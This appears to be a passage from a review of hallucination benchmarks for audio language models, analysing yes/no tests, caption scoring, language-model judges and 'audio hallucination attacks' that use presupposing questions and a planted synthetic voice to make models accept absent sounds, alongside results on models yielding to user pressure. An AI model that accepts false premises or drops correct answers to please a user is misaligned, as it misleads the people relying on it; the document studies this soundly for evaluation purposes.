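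Crowded scenes seem mainly to make models worse at telling present sounds from absent ones. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that complex audio amplifies a bias towards yes, but a stronger yes-bias would raise both the true-positive and false-positive rates, and here the true-positive rate fell sharply. Suppose a model starts with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 6%, which are typical of the averages in this study. With the changes above, it would end at 61% and 14%. Its sensitivity $d'$ would fall from 2.8 to 1.4, and its criterion $c$ would move towards no, from 0.1 to 0.4.

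Two features of the test could distort the rise in false alarms. Busy recordings probably contain more sounds that their captions leave out, so some of the extra yes answers may be right. But the absent sound chosen for a five-event clip has to be unlike all five events, which should make it easier to reject. It's unclear which effect is larger.

Lee and colleagues also asked whether a model that recognises the sounds in a clip is less likely to invent others. They selected the clips in which a model correctly answered yes for at least 75% of the sounds present and recalculated the false-positive rate for those clips alone. This rate was at most 0.3 points lower than the overall rate.

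This result is partly a consequence of how the comparison is set up. If a model says yes to 90% of the sounds that are present, and its misses are spread evenly, about four clips in five pass the 75% threshold. The selected clips then make up most of the full set, so their average can't differ much from the overall average. For example, if the false-positive rate is 8.0% overall and 7.7% in the selected clips, it is about 9.3% in the remaining clips. A gap of 1.6 points is still small, so the conclusion that the two are only weakly linked probably holds.

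The threshold may also select for yes-bias. A clip can pass because the model detected every sound in it, or because something about the clip made the model more likely to answer yes. Clips of the second kind should have more false alarms, which would hide any benefit of better detection.

### The wording moves the threshold

Each model answered under 12 prompts, which combined four questions with three instructions to reply only yes or no. For two of the models, the prompt that produced the most correct yes answers also produced the most false ones, and the prompt that produced the fewest correct yes answers produced the fewest false ones. This lets us calculate sensitivity and criterion at both extremes:

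| Model | Question | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | "Can you hear a sound of [sound]?" | 91.8% | 11.5% | 90% | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | "Is there any occurrence of [sound]?" | 86.4% | 5.6% | 90% | 2.7 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | "In this audio, is there any [sound]?" | 90.9% | 11.2% | 90% | 2.6 | −0.1 |
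| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | "Is there any occurrence of [sound]?" | 79.3% | 3.9% | 88% | 2.6 | +0.5 |

Changing the prompt cut the false-positive rate by half or more but barely affected sensitivity. The models distinguished present from absent sounds about equally well under both prompts, and only their readiness to answer yes changed.

The other two models show a similar trade-off across their prompts. Lee and colleagues ranked the 12 prompts from best to worst, once by true-positive rate and once by false-positive rate, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It ranged from −0.66 to −0.90 across the four models, so prompts that led a model to detect more of the present sounds also tended to make it report more absent ones.

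Audio Flamingo 3 was the most sensitive to wording. It answered yes for 3.4% of absent sounds when asked "Does this audio contain the sound of [sound]?" and for 21.0% when asked "Is there any occurrence of [sound]?", with the same instruction to answer in one word. The wording that made both Qwen models above less likely to answer yes gave Audio Flamingo 3 its highest false-positive rate, so no wording seems to be neutral for every model. A benchmark that uses a single prompt can therefore rank two models by how they respond to its phrasing.

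### How HalluAudio works

HalluAudio, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has far fewer questions but covers more tasks. Its speech clips come from Common Voice, its environmental sounds from FSD50K, and its music from GTZAN and two sets of recordings of the mridangam, a South Indian drum. Scripts filled in question templates, using either a clip's own annotations or deliberately wrong ones. A typical template is "Does the recording contain a '[label]' sound?" Other tasks cover the order, overlap or loudness of sounds, and some speech tasks use noise-only clips or questions about a speaker who isn't there.

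Two annotators and a senior reviewer, all PhD-level researchers in speech and audio, then checked whether questions matched their clips and had the right answers. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They revised or discarded 4–5% of the candidate questions. It is unclear whether they checked every question, because the main text describes three rounds of checks for each one, while the appendix describes inspection of "stratified subsets". The paper gives a total of 5,720 questions, but its counts for the individual tasks add up to 5,917.

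Accuracy is the main score. Zhao and colleagues also report the share of yes answers, the share of errors that are unrelated to the question, the share of refusals, and "conditional accuracy", which should show how often a model is right when it says yes and when it says no. But the printed formula for conditional accuracy gives overall accuracy on yes/no questions.

The share of yes answers is a common measure of yes-bias. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025), a study of vision models, subtracts 50 from this percentage to get a "prediction balance offset", which is positive when a model answers yes more than half the time. On a balanced test, the offset shows whether a model says yes too often or too rarely, but a model that answers at random also gets about zero, the ideal score.

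### Present and mismatched sounds

Two of HalluAudio's tasks can be used as a pair. The 260 "sound presence" questions ask about a label, and the 257 "mismatched query" questions ask about a random label that doesn't fit the clip. If the right answer to every presence question is yes, accuracy on those questions is the true-positive rate.

Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they do, but the scores leave little room for anything else. Qwen2-Audio correctly rejected only 11.4% of mismatched labels. If a share $q$ of the presence questions also concerned absent sounds, and it did equally badly on those, its presence score could be at most

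$$100\% - 88.6\% \times q$$

It scored 97.6%, so $q$ can be at most about 3%. The correct answer to nearly all the presence questions must be yes, unless the absent sounds were unusually easy to reject.

The two scores add up to 200 for a perfect model, and to 100 for a model that ignores the recording and says yes to a fixed share of questions, whatever that share is.

| Model | Sound presence | Mismatched query | Sum |
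|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 88.0% | 98.2% | 186 |
| MiMo-Audio | 71.5% | 95.3% | 167 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 99.2% | 62.7% | 162 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 95.4% | 39.8% | 135 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 27.0% | 83.7% | 111 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 97.6% | 11.4% | 109 |
| Kimi-Audio | 93.6% | 6.4% | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.1% | 78.2% | 88 |
| Pengi | 34.3% | 46.1% | 80 |

Kimi-Audio answered yes for 93.6% of the sounds that were present and did not answer no for 93.6% of those that were absent. Judging by the mismatched score, its excellent presence score seems to come from answering yes almost every time. Qwen2.5-Omni had a lower presence score, but its answers clearly depended on the recording.

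Step-Audio-2 and MiMo-Audio have similar sums but make very different errors. Step-Audio-2 missed almost no present sounds but reported up to 37% of absent ones as present, while MiMo-Audio missed more than a quarter of the present sounds but reported at most 5% of absent ones as present. MiMo-Audio is much better for someone who cares only about hallucinated sounds, but someone who needs to catch every alarm in a recording might choose Step-Audio-2.

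Zhao and colleagues reworded 1,000 of their questions and concluded that wording makes little difference, because the accuracy of five models changed by only 0.7 points on average. This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, but accuracy is the wrong measure for detecting a change in yes-bias. For Qwen3-Omni-30B, the two prompts in the earlier table differ by about a quarter of a point in balanced accuracy, yet one produces twice as many false alarms. To rule out an effect of wording, Zhao and colleagues would have to report accuracy separately for present and absent sounds.

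### Refusals

Gemini 2.5 Flash has a sum below 100, which a fixed bias toward yes or no cannot produce. Refusals are probably the main reason, because HalluAudio counts them as errors. Zhao and colleagues report that Gemini often refused to answer across the environmental-sound tasks.

Gemini answered no for 78.2% of absent sounds and correctly answered yes for 10.1% of present ones. If it was no more likely to answer no when a sound was present than when it was absent, at least 11.7% of its replies to the presence questions were neither yes nor no. The true figure could be far higher.

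Some of these refusals may not reflect any judgment about the sound. On a speech question in the same benchmark, Gemini replied that it had no access to external audio files. Such a reply could come from the model's training or from a fault in how the test delivered the clip, and the scores don't show which.

Gemini's poor result is not evidence of hallucinated sounds, whether it came from refusals or wrong "no" answers, because neither reports a sound. Gemini affirmed at most 22% of the mismatched labels, whereas GPT-4o-Audio may have affirmed as many as 60%. Yet GPT-4o-Audio averages 71.0% over all seven environmental-sound tasks and Gemini averages 39.4%. That average is even weaker evidence about invented sounds because it also includes questions about order, overlap and loudness.

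### Where the default answer comes from

Audio Flamingo 3 affirmed between 76% and 94% of present sounds in Lee and colleagues' test, depending on the prompt, but only 27% in HalluAudio. The two benchmarks use different clips and different ways of reading the answer. Lee and colleagues told the models to reply with one word, while HalluAudio searches a free reply for keywords, so a reply that describes the sound without saying yes would count as wrong. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) raises a similar concern about the vision test, where researchers can either search the written answer or compare the probabilities of particular words. Whatever the explanation, a model's tendency to say yes isn't fixed across tests.

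Some models may give a default answer when they can't use the sound, and on a question about whether a sound is present, that default could be yes or no. *VocalGrad* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) found signs of this without using yes/no questions. It altered speech clips so that a quality such as volume or background noise rose or fell, and asked models whether that quality would "increase" or "decrease" over time. People averaged 94.4%, while the best of five models managed 51.8%. In a simpler version with pure tones, Audio Flamingo 3 and Step-Audio 2 mini scored exactly 50.0% in all four categories. Half the correct answers were "increase", so a model that gave the same answer every time would get that score.

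Yes-bias in audio language models probably doesn't come from the text models inside them. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares yes/no questions with neutral questions offering options A and B. In English, five text models gave between 31% and 203% more answers equivalent to no when the questions were in yes/no form.

Later training is a more likely source. *CAST* (2026), a paper on vision models, repeats earlier work's explanation that developers fine-tuned these models mostly on questions whose answer was yes. The same could easily happen with audio, because captions list the sounds in a clip and rarely mention absent ones. This explanation would also fit the strong yes-bias of early models such as SALMONN and the lower false-positive rates of newer ones, although the tests of newer models also used easier absent sounds.

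### What a forced answer leaves out

A one-word answer looks the same whether the model is nearly certain or close to undecided. Lee and colleagues recovered some of this information by comparing the probabilities of the two words. Their confidence in a yes is

$$\text{confidence in yes} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

and their confidence in a no has $P(\text{no})$ on top. When the models were right, their confidence was usually high. When they were wrong, it was spread much more evenly from low to high. A false yes was therefore often a near tie, and a system that reported only high-confidence sounds would avoid some hallucinations.

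It wouldn't avoid all false answers, because some also came with high confidence. It would also miss more real sounds in crowded recordings, where the models' confidence in correct answers fell. The formula ignores any probability the model gave to other words, such as "unsure", so a model can appear confident even when "unsure" was its most likely answer. Outside researchers can't always make the calculation, since some commercial models, including Gemini 3 Flash, don't provide the probabilities.

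## Free descriptions and open answers checked claim by claim

A yes/no test can only catch invented sounds that the tester thought to ask about. A free description can mention any sound, so the tester has to pick out each claim and check it. Early tests did this by matching nouns against a reference, while newer ones use a second language model to read the whole answer.

### CHAIR

The noun-matching method comes from CHAIR, the captioning measure that Li and colleagues replaced with POPE. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced it as "Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance". It works with a fixed list of 80 kinds of object. A program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular and uses a list of synonyms to map words to objects, so that "player" counts as a person. It then compares the objects in the caption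 with a list of what the image contains and calculates two rates:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

In one example, a model captioned a photograph "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is hallucinated, so the instance rate $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 33%. The sentence rate $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 100%, because the caption's only sentence contains at least one hallucinated object.

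On the standard test images, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions included a hallucinated object, depending on the model. Captions that scored higher on similarity to human captions didn't always contain fewer hallucinations. Training a model called TopDown to maximise CIDEr, a measure of this similarity, raised its CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of its captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

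Rohrbach and colleagues also looked for the influence of the language prior. They trained a text-only model to predict each word of a caption from the words before it, and an image model to predict objects from the image alone. Given an image of a plate of food, one captioning model wrote "broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. The text-only model's first guess for that word was "fork", while the image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. Captioning models that hallucinated more tended to make errors that the text-only model would have predicted.

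### ECHO

Kuan and colleagues, whose yes/no test adapts POPE to recordings, also adapted CHAIR under the name ECHO. ECHO replaces objects in an image with sounds in a clip, and a sound counts as hallucinated if the reference for that clip doesn't mention it:

$$\text{ECHO}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned sounds missing from the reference}}{\text{all sounds mentioned}}$$

$$\text{ECHO}_s = \frac{\text{descriptions with at least one such sound}}{\text{all descriptions}}$$

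A model could keep both rates low by saying very little, so there is also a measure of coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{reference sounds that the description mentions}}{\text{all reference sounds}}$$

Suppose the reference for the ocean clip lists waves and wind, and a model writes "Waves roll onto the shore while seagulls call overhead." One of the two sounds it mentions, the seagulls, is not in the reference, so the instance rate is 50%. The sentence rate is 100%. Coverage is 50% because the model left out the wind. If it had also mentioned the wind, coverage would have risen to 100% and the instance rate would have fallen to 33%, even though the seagulls would still have been the only invented sound.

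This calculation leaves out "shore", which is a noun but not a sound. A cruder program that treated every noun as a sound would find two of the three nouns missing from the reference, for an instance rate of 67%.

Most of the audio language models scored about the same on ECHO as a specialised audio captioner. These models had answered yes for more than half of the absent sounds in the yes/no test, so a strong yes-bias evidently doesn't make a model invent unusually many sounds when it can choose what to mention.

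Kuan and colleagues also had GPT-4 check the descriptions. For most of the models, this gave a lower instance rate than noun matching did, probably because GPT-4 can recognise "surf" as another word for waves, whereas noun matching may count it as an invention.

### Why a missing noun is weak evidence

Like differences in wording, incomplete references distort these rates. They also cause faulty negatives in yes/no tests. Rohrbach and colleagues found that people often don't mention every object in a scene, so the team combined human captions with a separate set of object labels. The labels were incomplete too. For example, they included "dining table" but not the coffee tables and side tables that people also call tables. Using either source alone gave higher hallucination rates, which the team considered wrong.

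With sound, this can penalise a model for identifying more of what is in a clip. For example, the ocean clip might also contain footsteps and distant talking that the reference omits. A model that correctly reports all four sounds would then get an instance rate of 50% despite inventing nothing, while a model that reports only waves would get 0%.

Some claims can't be checked against the input. If a model says that waves are breaking on an empty beach, for example, the recording can't show whether the beach is empty. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates "intrinsic" object hallucinations, which are wrong or definitely not in the image, from "extrinsic" ones, which nobody can verify from the image, but noun matching treats both kinds alike.

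CHAIR also ignores hedging. A successor, *ALOHa* (2024), uses a language model to find the objects in a caption and scores each one separately. ALOHa isn't limited to 80 kinds of object, and it doesn't penalise a caption for objects that the caption describes as uncertain.

Noun matching can also miss false claims. The only noun in "The waves stop, then start again" may be correct, but the sentence is false if the waves never stop. To catch errors like this, a scorer has to check the description's claims about each sound as well as the sounds it names.

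### The questions in MISHAP-Bench

Soi and colleagues built MISHAP-Bench to check whole answers in this way. It has 3,000 clips from six existing datasets, with 1,000 each of music, environmental sound and speech. Every clip has a text description from its dataset. For environmental sounds this is a caption or the uploader's note, and for speech it is a transcript. Some music clips are single strokes on a mridangam, and their descriptions give only the type of stroke and the drum's pitch. The researchers used a language model to remove clips with vague descriptions, such as "Some sounds can be heard".

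NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which can itself process audio, received each clip with its description and wrote four questions about it, making 12,000 in total. Half are "context" questions, about what is in the clip. Each of these contains a false premise of one of three types:

- Contradicted Premise changes something that is in the clip. One question asks how many drum-kit hits are audible when, according to the description, the percussive sounds come from a guitar.
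- Absent Premise adds something that isn't there, such as cat meows in a clip of a doorbell.
- False Negation denies something that is there. One question claims that a speaker never names William, although the transcript shows that the speaker does.

Only Absent Premise questions directly test for hallucinated sounds. A model that accepts a Contradicted Premise may have misheard the guitar, and a model that accepts a False Negation has denied a real sound rather than inventing one.

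Each type's share of the context questions can be calculated from the published rates, because a model's overall context rate is the average of its rates on the three types, weighted by the number of questions in each. A mix of about 59% Contradicted Premise, 19% Absent Premise and 22% False Negation reproduces the figures for all ten models. The benchmark therefore has about 1,100 Absent Premise questions, less than a tenth of its total.

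The other 6,000 questions test knowledge of topics related to the clip, so a model can get all of them wrong without inventing a sound. They use four strategies. Niche Specifics questions require an obscure fact. Unknowable Provenance questions require information that no recording could reveal, such as who recorded a breaking glass and with which microphone. False Authority questions cite an invented source, such as a "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas", and False Premise questions include a false claim about the world, such as that Alberta is a US state.

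### The groundedness judge

A groundedness judge is a language model that decides whether the claims in an answer have support in the evidence. In MISHAP-Bench the judge is Qwen3.8-27B, which works through each answer as follows:

1. It receives the question, the model's answer, the description of the clip and a rubric for that particular question. Another language model, MiniMax M3, wrote the rubrics in the form "Hallucinated if ... Grounded if ...".
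2. It also sees six example answers with the verdicts that people gave them, three grounded and three hallucinated.
3. It checks every claim in the answer. For knowledge questions, it can run up to three web searches.
4. It gives one verdict for the whole answer, grounded or hallucinated.

The judge has only the description as evidence for the context half. It doesn't have access to the clip, and web search can't show whether a cat meowed in it.

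Suppose the description of the ocean clip mentions only waves. A model is asked how many times a dog barks and replies that there is no dog, only waves and some wind. The model has corrected the false premise, and if there is wind in the clip, everything it said is true. But a judge that applies its instructions strictly would find no support for the wind in the description and might call the answer hallucinated, so the incomplete-reference problem remains even with a more capable reader.

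The same gap can affect the questions. Nemotron might mention a sound that is in the clip but missing from the description, which would make the question's premise true. Soi and colleagues had a language model check that every question used its strategy correctly, but this model also compared the question with the description, so it couldn't catch this mistake. They acknowledge that the descriptions may not capture every audible detail and suggest using judges that can process audio.

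Because the judge gives one verdict per answer, the hallucination rate resembles CHAIR's sentence rate and probably counts against models that say more. If 5% of a model's claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n$$

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being hallucinated, the chance that a response contains at least one hallucination is about 10% for two claims and 40% for ten. A model that makes more claims per response could therefore have a much higher hallucination rate per response than one that makes fewer, even if both were equally reliable per claim.

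### How well the judge agrees with people

Seven graduate researchers labelled 1,000 answers as grounded or hallucinated. The judge's labels matched theirs on 90.1% of the answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.797. Agreement between people was 4.2 percentage points higher, at about 94%, and their kappa was 0.08 higher, at about 0.88.

Soi and colleagues built the judge in stages to see which parts helped. The rubrics improved agreement the most. Adding the labelled examples and refining the instructions also helped, but web search made little difference.

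The 90.1% agreement is probably somewhat too high for new answers, because Soi and colleagues measured it on the same 1,000 labels they had used to revise the rubrics and instructions and as a source of examples for the judge. With two other versions of the rubrics, the judge agreed with people on 86.4% and 89.3% of answers. With two other versions of the instructions, it agreed on 87.3% and 87.6%. Agreement in the high 80s therefore seems a reasonable guess for answers not used in the tuning.

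It's also unclear how well these labels reveal errors the judge makes because it can't hear the clip. The annotators could play the clip, but they also saw the description and the rubric. The judge's instructions for knowledge questions describe the example verdicts as coming from a person "reading exactly what you are reading". If annotators mostly relied on the text for context questions too, they would have been prone to the same errors as the judge, and high agreement would be weak evidence that the verdicts match the recording. A better check would be to have people judge the context answers from the sound alone, without seeing the descriptions.

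*Audio Hallucination Attacks* gives its judge, GPT-5.2, the narrower task of deciding whether an answer accepts that one particular absent sound exists. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 92.4% of 200 randomly chosen examples. The margin of error for a sample this small is nearly four points either way, so the agreement rate isn't clearly better than the MISHAP-Bench judge's. But the narrower task is closer to the definition of a hallucinated sound.

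A judge that disagrees with people on a tenth of answers can still estimate an overall rate well if its mistakes in the two directions cancel out. Soi and colleagues found that the judge's overall rates were close to the human ones, but this may not hold for every model, since the mistakes could depend on a model's style of answering. The judge also comes from the same family as three of the models it assessed. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since one of the three, Qwen3-Omni, ranked in the lower half, but agreement figures for each model would settle whether there is any.

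### Correctness scores and human judgment

Soi and colleagues also tested whether older benchmarks measure hallucination at all. They collected roughly equal numbers of answers from eight open models, 1,000 to questions from Cheng and colleagues' AHa-Bench and 1,000 to questions from HalluAudio. They scored each set with the benchmark's own method, human annotators and their own judge.

On both benchmarks, the original scorer reported much higher hallucination rates than the human annotators, while the groundedness judge's rates were close to theirs. The judge wasn't simply lenient, since both it and the annotators reported considerably more hallucination on MISHAP-Bench than on the other two sets.

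The gap arises because Soi and colleagues converted the original correctness scores into hallucination rates. As a result, answers that admit uncertainty, correct a misleading question, or are true but incomplete can count as hallucinations.

In an example from HalluAudio, Zhao and colleagues asked 11 models what the speaker says in a clip that contains only noise. They marked one model correct for answering that there is white noise. Six others invented words for the speaker. The remaining four didn't report any speech: one said "I don't know", one said it had no access to the recording, one offered to talk about the weather, and one said "static", which is arguably as good an answer as the one marked correct. Counting all wrong answers as hallucinations gives 10 out of 11, while counting only invented speech gives six.

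Refusals probably account for much of the gap on HalluAudio, which counts them as errors. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio, one of the eight models in the comparison, refused extremely often when asked to count words or compare speaking speeds.

A plain yes to a question about an absent sound is a hallucination on either view. False-positive rates from yes/no tests are therefore fairly safe measures of hallucination, provided they count only answers that really say yes. The comparison is mainly a reason not to treat an overall error rate as a hallucination rate.

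Human annotators and the judge both applied Soi and colleagues' definition, so their agreement can't show that the definition is right. Someone who relies on a model to detect alarms would count "I cannot tell" as a failure, so the older scores are more useful for that purpose.

### Results

The table gives hallucination rates for nine of the ten models. The three middle columns cover the context questions in each domain, and the last column covers Absent Premise questions across all three domains.

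| Model | All questions | Context, music | Context, sound | Context, speech | Absent Premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36.1% | 56.8% | 50.6% | 37.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 36.5% | 73.6% | 62.6% | 9.5% | 34.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 50.5% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 30.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 53.6% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 29.4% | 57.6% |
| Covo-Audio | 61.3% | 88.3% | 84.3% | 46.6% | 69.6% |
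| Qwen3-Omni | 63.6% | 84.5% | 82.2% | 38.0% | 70.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 64.2% | 77.7% | 69.4% | 48.5% | 73.8% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 71.8% | 85.2% | 76.0% | 58.0% | 83.7% |
| MiMo-Audio | 74.8% | 87.2% | 84.5% | 63.9% | 90.9% |

The tenth model, Xiaomi's much larger MiMo-V2.5, hallucinated on 47.5% of all questions and 48.5% of Absent Premise questions. All ten models hallucinated on more than half of the context questions about music and more than half of those about environmental sound.

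The two leading models are effectively tied overall. With 12,000 questions, random variation alone could shift either rate by almost a percentage point, and errors by the judge could shift it further. But they differ widely on Absent Premise questions, which matter most for hallucinated sounds. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate of any model, at 34.8%, while Qwen2.5-Omni hallucinated on about half of them. This difference is hard to see in the overall score, which averages in many questions about other things.

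Gemini's hallucination rate also varies much more between types of audio than Qwen2.5-Omni's. It was 9.5% on context questions about speech and 73.6% on those about music.

All the models did better on context questions about speech than on those about music or environmental sound. Soi and colleagues suggest that spoken words give a model explicit evidence against a false premise, whereas music and other sounds need more interpretation. The gap may also come partly from the evidence given to the judge. The judge can easily verify a true statement about what someone said, because a transcript records nearly every word in a clip, but it may reject true statements about the many sounds that a one-sentence caption leaves out.

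For nine of the ten models, False Negation was the easiest type of context question. MiMo-Audio accepted false premises or made other unsupported claims on 90.9% of Absent Premise questions but only 50.6% of False Negation ones. This may be because a model that recognises a sound has direct evidence against a claim that the sound is missing, while a recording without a cat contains no direct evidence that the cat is absent. The False Negation rate could also be lower if more of those questions were about speech, where all the models did better.

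### Abstaining and misleading questions

Declining to answer lowers a model's hallucination rate, and Qwen2.5-Omni declined often. On knowledge questions about environmental sound and speech, it abstained about three-quarters of the time and hallucinated in 15.2% and 18.1% of all answers, respectively. If none of the abstentions counted as hallucinations, it hallucinated in about 60% of the remaining answers for sound and 70% for speech. Its results by strategy show the same pattern, with hallucinations on only 1.4% of Unknowable Provenance questions, where declining is the right response, but on 54.6% of questions containing a false fact.

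These figures come from the knowledge half, and Soi and colleagues don't give the equivalent breakdown for context questions. MISHAP-Bench also has no measure like ECHO's coverage, so it doesn't show how much useful information a model leaves out to achieve a low rate.

Models seem to invent far less in response to ordinary requests than to these misleading questions. When Huang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni for plain descriptions, 10.25% included an invented event, but the same model hallucinated on 49.6% of MISHAP-Bench's Absent Premise questions. The studies used different clips and judges, and the MISHAP-Bench figure counts any unsupported claim in the answer, but the gap is so large that the questions probably account for much of it.

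The contrast is even larger for MiMo-Audio. When HalluAudio asked directly whether a clip contained a sound that was absent, the model correctly answered no 95.3% of the time. On MISHAP-Bench, where the questions assumed that an absent sound was present, it hallucinated on 90.9% of them. HalluAudio picked its absent sounds at random, while MISHAP-Bench used plausible ones, so the form of the question may not explain the whole difference.

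## Questions that take an absent sound for granted

"Is there a seagull in this recording?" and "How far away is the seagull?" test different things. If the recording has no gull, "no" is a complete answer to the first question. The second is a presupposing question, which means it takes the gull for granted. Any distance is wrong, so a model can answer well only by rejecting the premise ("I can't hear a seagull") or at least declining to accept it.

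Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, illustrate the problem with the question "How old is the king of France?" Someone who answers "65" leaves the other person believing that France has a king. Linguists call it "accommodation" when someone adopts an assumption like this to keep the conversation going. Accommodation is usually harmless, but it lets false beliefs pass without discussion. Presuppositions often persuade people more than direct assertions do, according to *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025).

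Asking a model whether an absent sound is present tests whether it can judge that the sound is missing, while asking a question that presupposes the sound tests whether it makes that judgment unprompted.

### How the test works

Ashish Seth and colleagues compare the two kinds of question in *Audio Hallucination Attacks*. Their benchmark, AHA-Eval, has about 6,500 pairs of a question and a clip. (It is unrelated to the AHA-Eval of Chen and colleagues.) They built it in four steps:

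1. They took clips of everyday sounds and music that already had several human-written captions. Gemini 3 Pro compared the captions for each clip and rejected the clip if they disagreed about the main sounds.
2. For each remaining clip, Gemini proposed four sounds that the captions didn't mention. Two were plausible for the scene and two were random.
3. Each absent sound became a direct question ("Is a dog barking present in the audio?") and a presupposing one ("How many times does a cow moo in the recording?").
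4. For a second version of the test, a synthetic voice at the start of the clip mentions the absent sound, as in "Wait, I definitely heard a dog barking in the distance."

GPT-5.2 then judged whether each answer treated the absent sound as real. Its judgments matched human judgments on 92.4% of 200 answers. The attack success rate is the share of answers that treated the absent sound as real. For a direct yes/no question, this is the false-positive rate.

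The first step checks that the captions agree, but they can all leave out the same sound. The project page for *Audio Hallucination Attacks* has two doubtful examples. One treats a hi-hat as absent from a hip-hop track with a snare, a tambourine and crash cymbals. The other treats a drum machine as absent from a dancehall track, although dancehall relies heavily on electronic drums. Some of the plausible "absent" sounds may be present, so the results for random sounds are more reliable.

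### Typed questions

These are the attack success rates without the added voice:

| Model | Random, direct | Random, presupposing | Plausible, direct | Plausible, presupposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.9% | 87.1% | 15.6% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.9% | 59.7% | 22.0% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 22.6% | 76.3% | 21.4% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23.6% | 68.7% | 28.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 Audio | 24.4% | 84.4% | 64.3% | 90.7% |
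| R1-AQA | 71.7% | 80.0% | 80.1% | 77.6% |

For five of the six models, the wording of the question affected the answers more than the choice of absent sound did. When asked directly, Audio Flamingo 3 almost never said that a randomly chosen absent sound was present, but it accepted the premise of 87.1% of questions that assumed such a sound was present. The sixth model, R1-AQA, accepted most absent sounds however the question was worded.

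Models usually gave more false reports of plausible sounds than of random ones. On direct questions, Qwen3-Omni had a slightly lower rate for plausible sounds in Seth and colleagues' table, although they say the pattern held for every model. R1-AQA's results on plausible sounds also contradict their claim that presupposing questions always had a higher success rate than direct ones.

The type of audio may matter too. Soi and colleagues found that every model in their benchmark endorsed false premises most often in music, but the AHA-Eval table combines music with other sounds.

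### Mishearing or going along

If a model mistakes the hiss of a wave for a gull, it should say yes when asked directly whether there is a gull. Each absent sound in AHA-Eval has both kinds of question, which allows a rough limit on how much mishearing can explain. The share of sounds that a model denies when asked directly but accepts as a premise must be at least the difference between the two rates. For Gemini 3 Pro and random sounds, this is

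$$59.7\% - 10.9\% = 48.8\%$$

For at least about half of the random sounds, Gemini 3 Pro accepted a question's premise that the sound was present, but would have denied it if asked directly. Even if mishearing caused every false yes to a direct question, it would explain at most 18% of the false premises the model accepted. The figure for Audio Flamingo 3 is about 2%.

This calculation assumes that a model that answers "no" didn't detect the sound. But a model with weak evidence for a gull might answer no when asked directly and still describe the gull when a user says it is there. We can't rule this out with AHA-Eval because it has no questions about present sounds, which we would need to calculate sensitivity and criterion. The concern is most serious for Audio Flamingo 3, whose 1.9% may partly reflect a tendency to say no, since it affirmed only 27% of present sounds in HalluAudio.

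Mishearing still seems unlikely to be the main cause, because language models also accept false premises when there is no audio. Lachenmaier and colleagues asked text models about the positions of German political parties, using direct questions ("Is it true that...?") and loaded ones ("Did the voters discover that...?"). GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 41.4% of its answers to loaded questions and clearly rejected it in 38.1%. Even for facts on which GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the premise on all three attempts for only 52.7% of the loaded questions.

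Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models may imitate the human habit of avoiding open disagreement. Seth and colleagues instead argue that audio models do not check whether the sound exists, citing the finding that Qwen2.5-Omni attends less to the audio when a question presupposes the sound.

*Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare these explanations. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions about recordings, then tried to change the models' answers without changing the recordings. The table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer. The questions come from MMAR, a benchmark of difficult reasoning about speech, sound and music.

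| What the user does | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks "Are you sure?" | 7.2% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Strongly rejects the answer | 7.4% | 15.9% | 15.3% |
| Suggests a wrong answer | 13.8% | 21.0% | 9.4% |
| Takes a wrong answer for granted | 72.6% | 54.5% | 39.9% |

In the last row, the user asks the model to analyse the audio "about" the wrong answer. If the models were mainly trying to please the user, open disagreement should have worked well too, but it was far less effective. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model has its earlier answer in context in the first three rows but not in the last.

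Another result suggests that a model can rely on a question's premise instead of checking the recording. When given a correct premise, Audio Flamingo 3 corrected 72.7% of its initially wrong answers. A false premise overturned almost the same share of its right answers, so whether the premise matched the recording made little difference.

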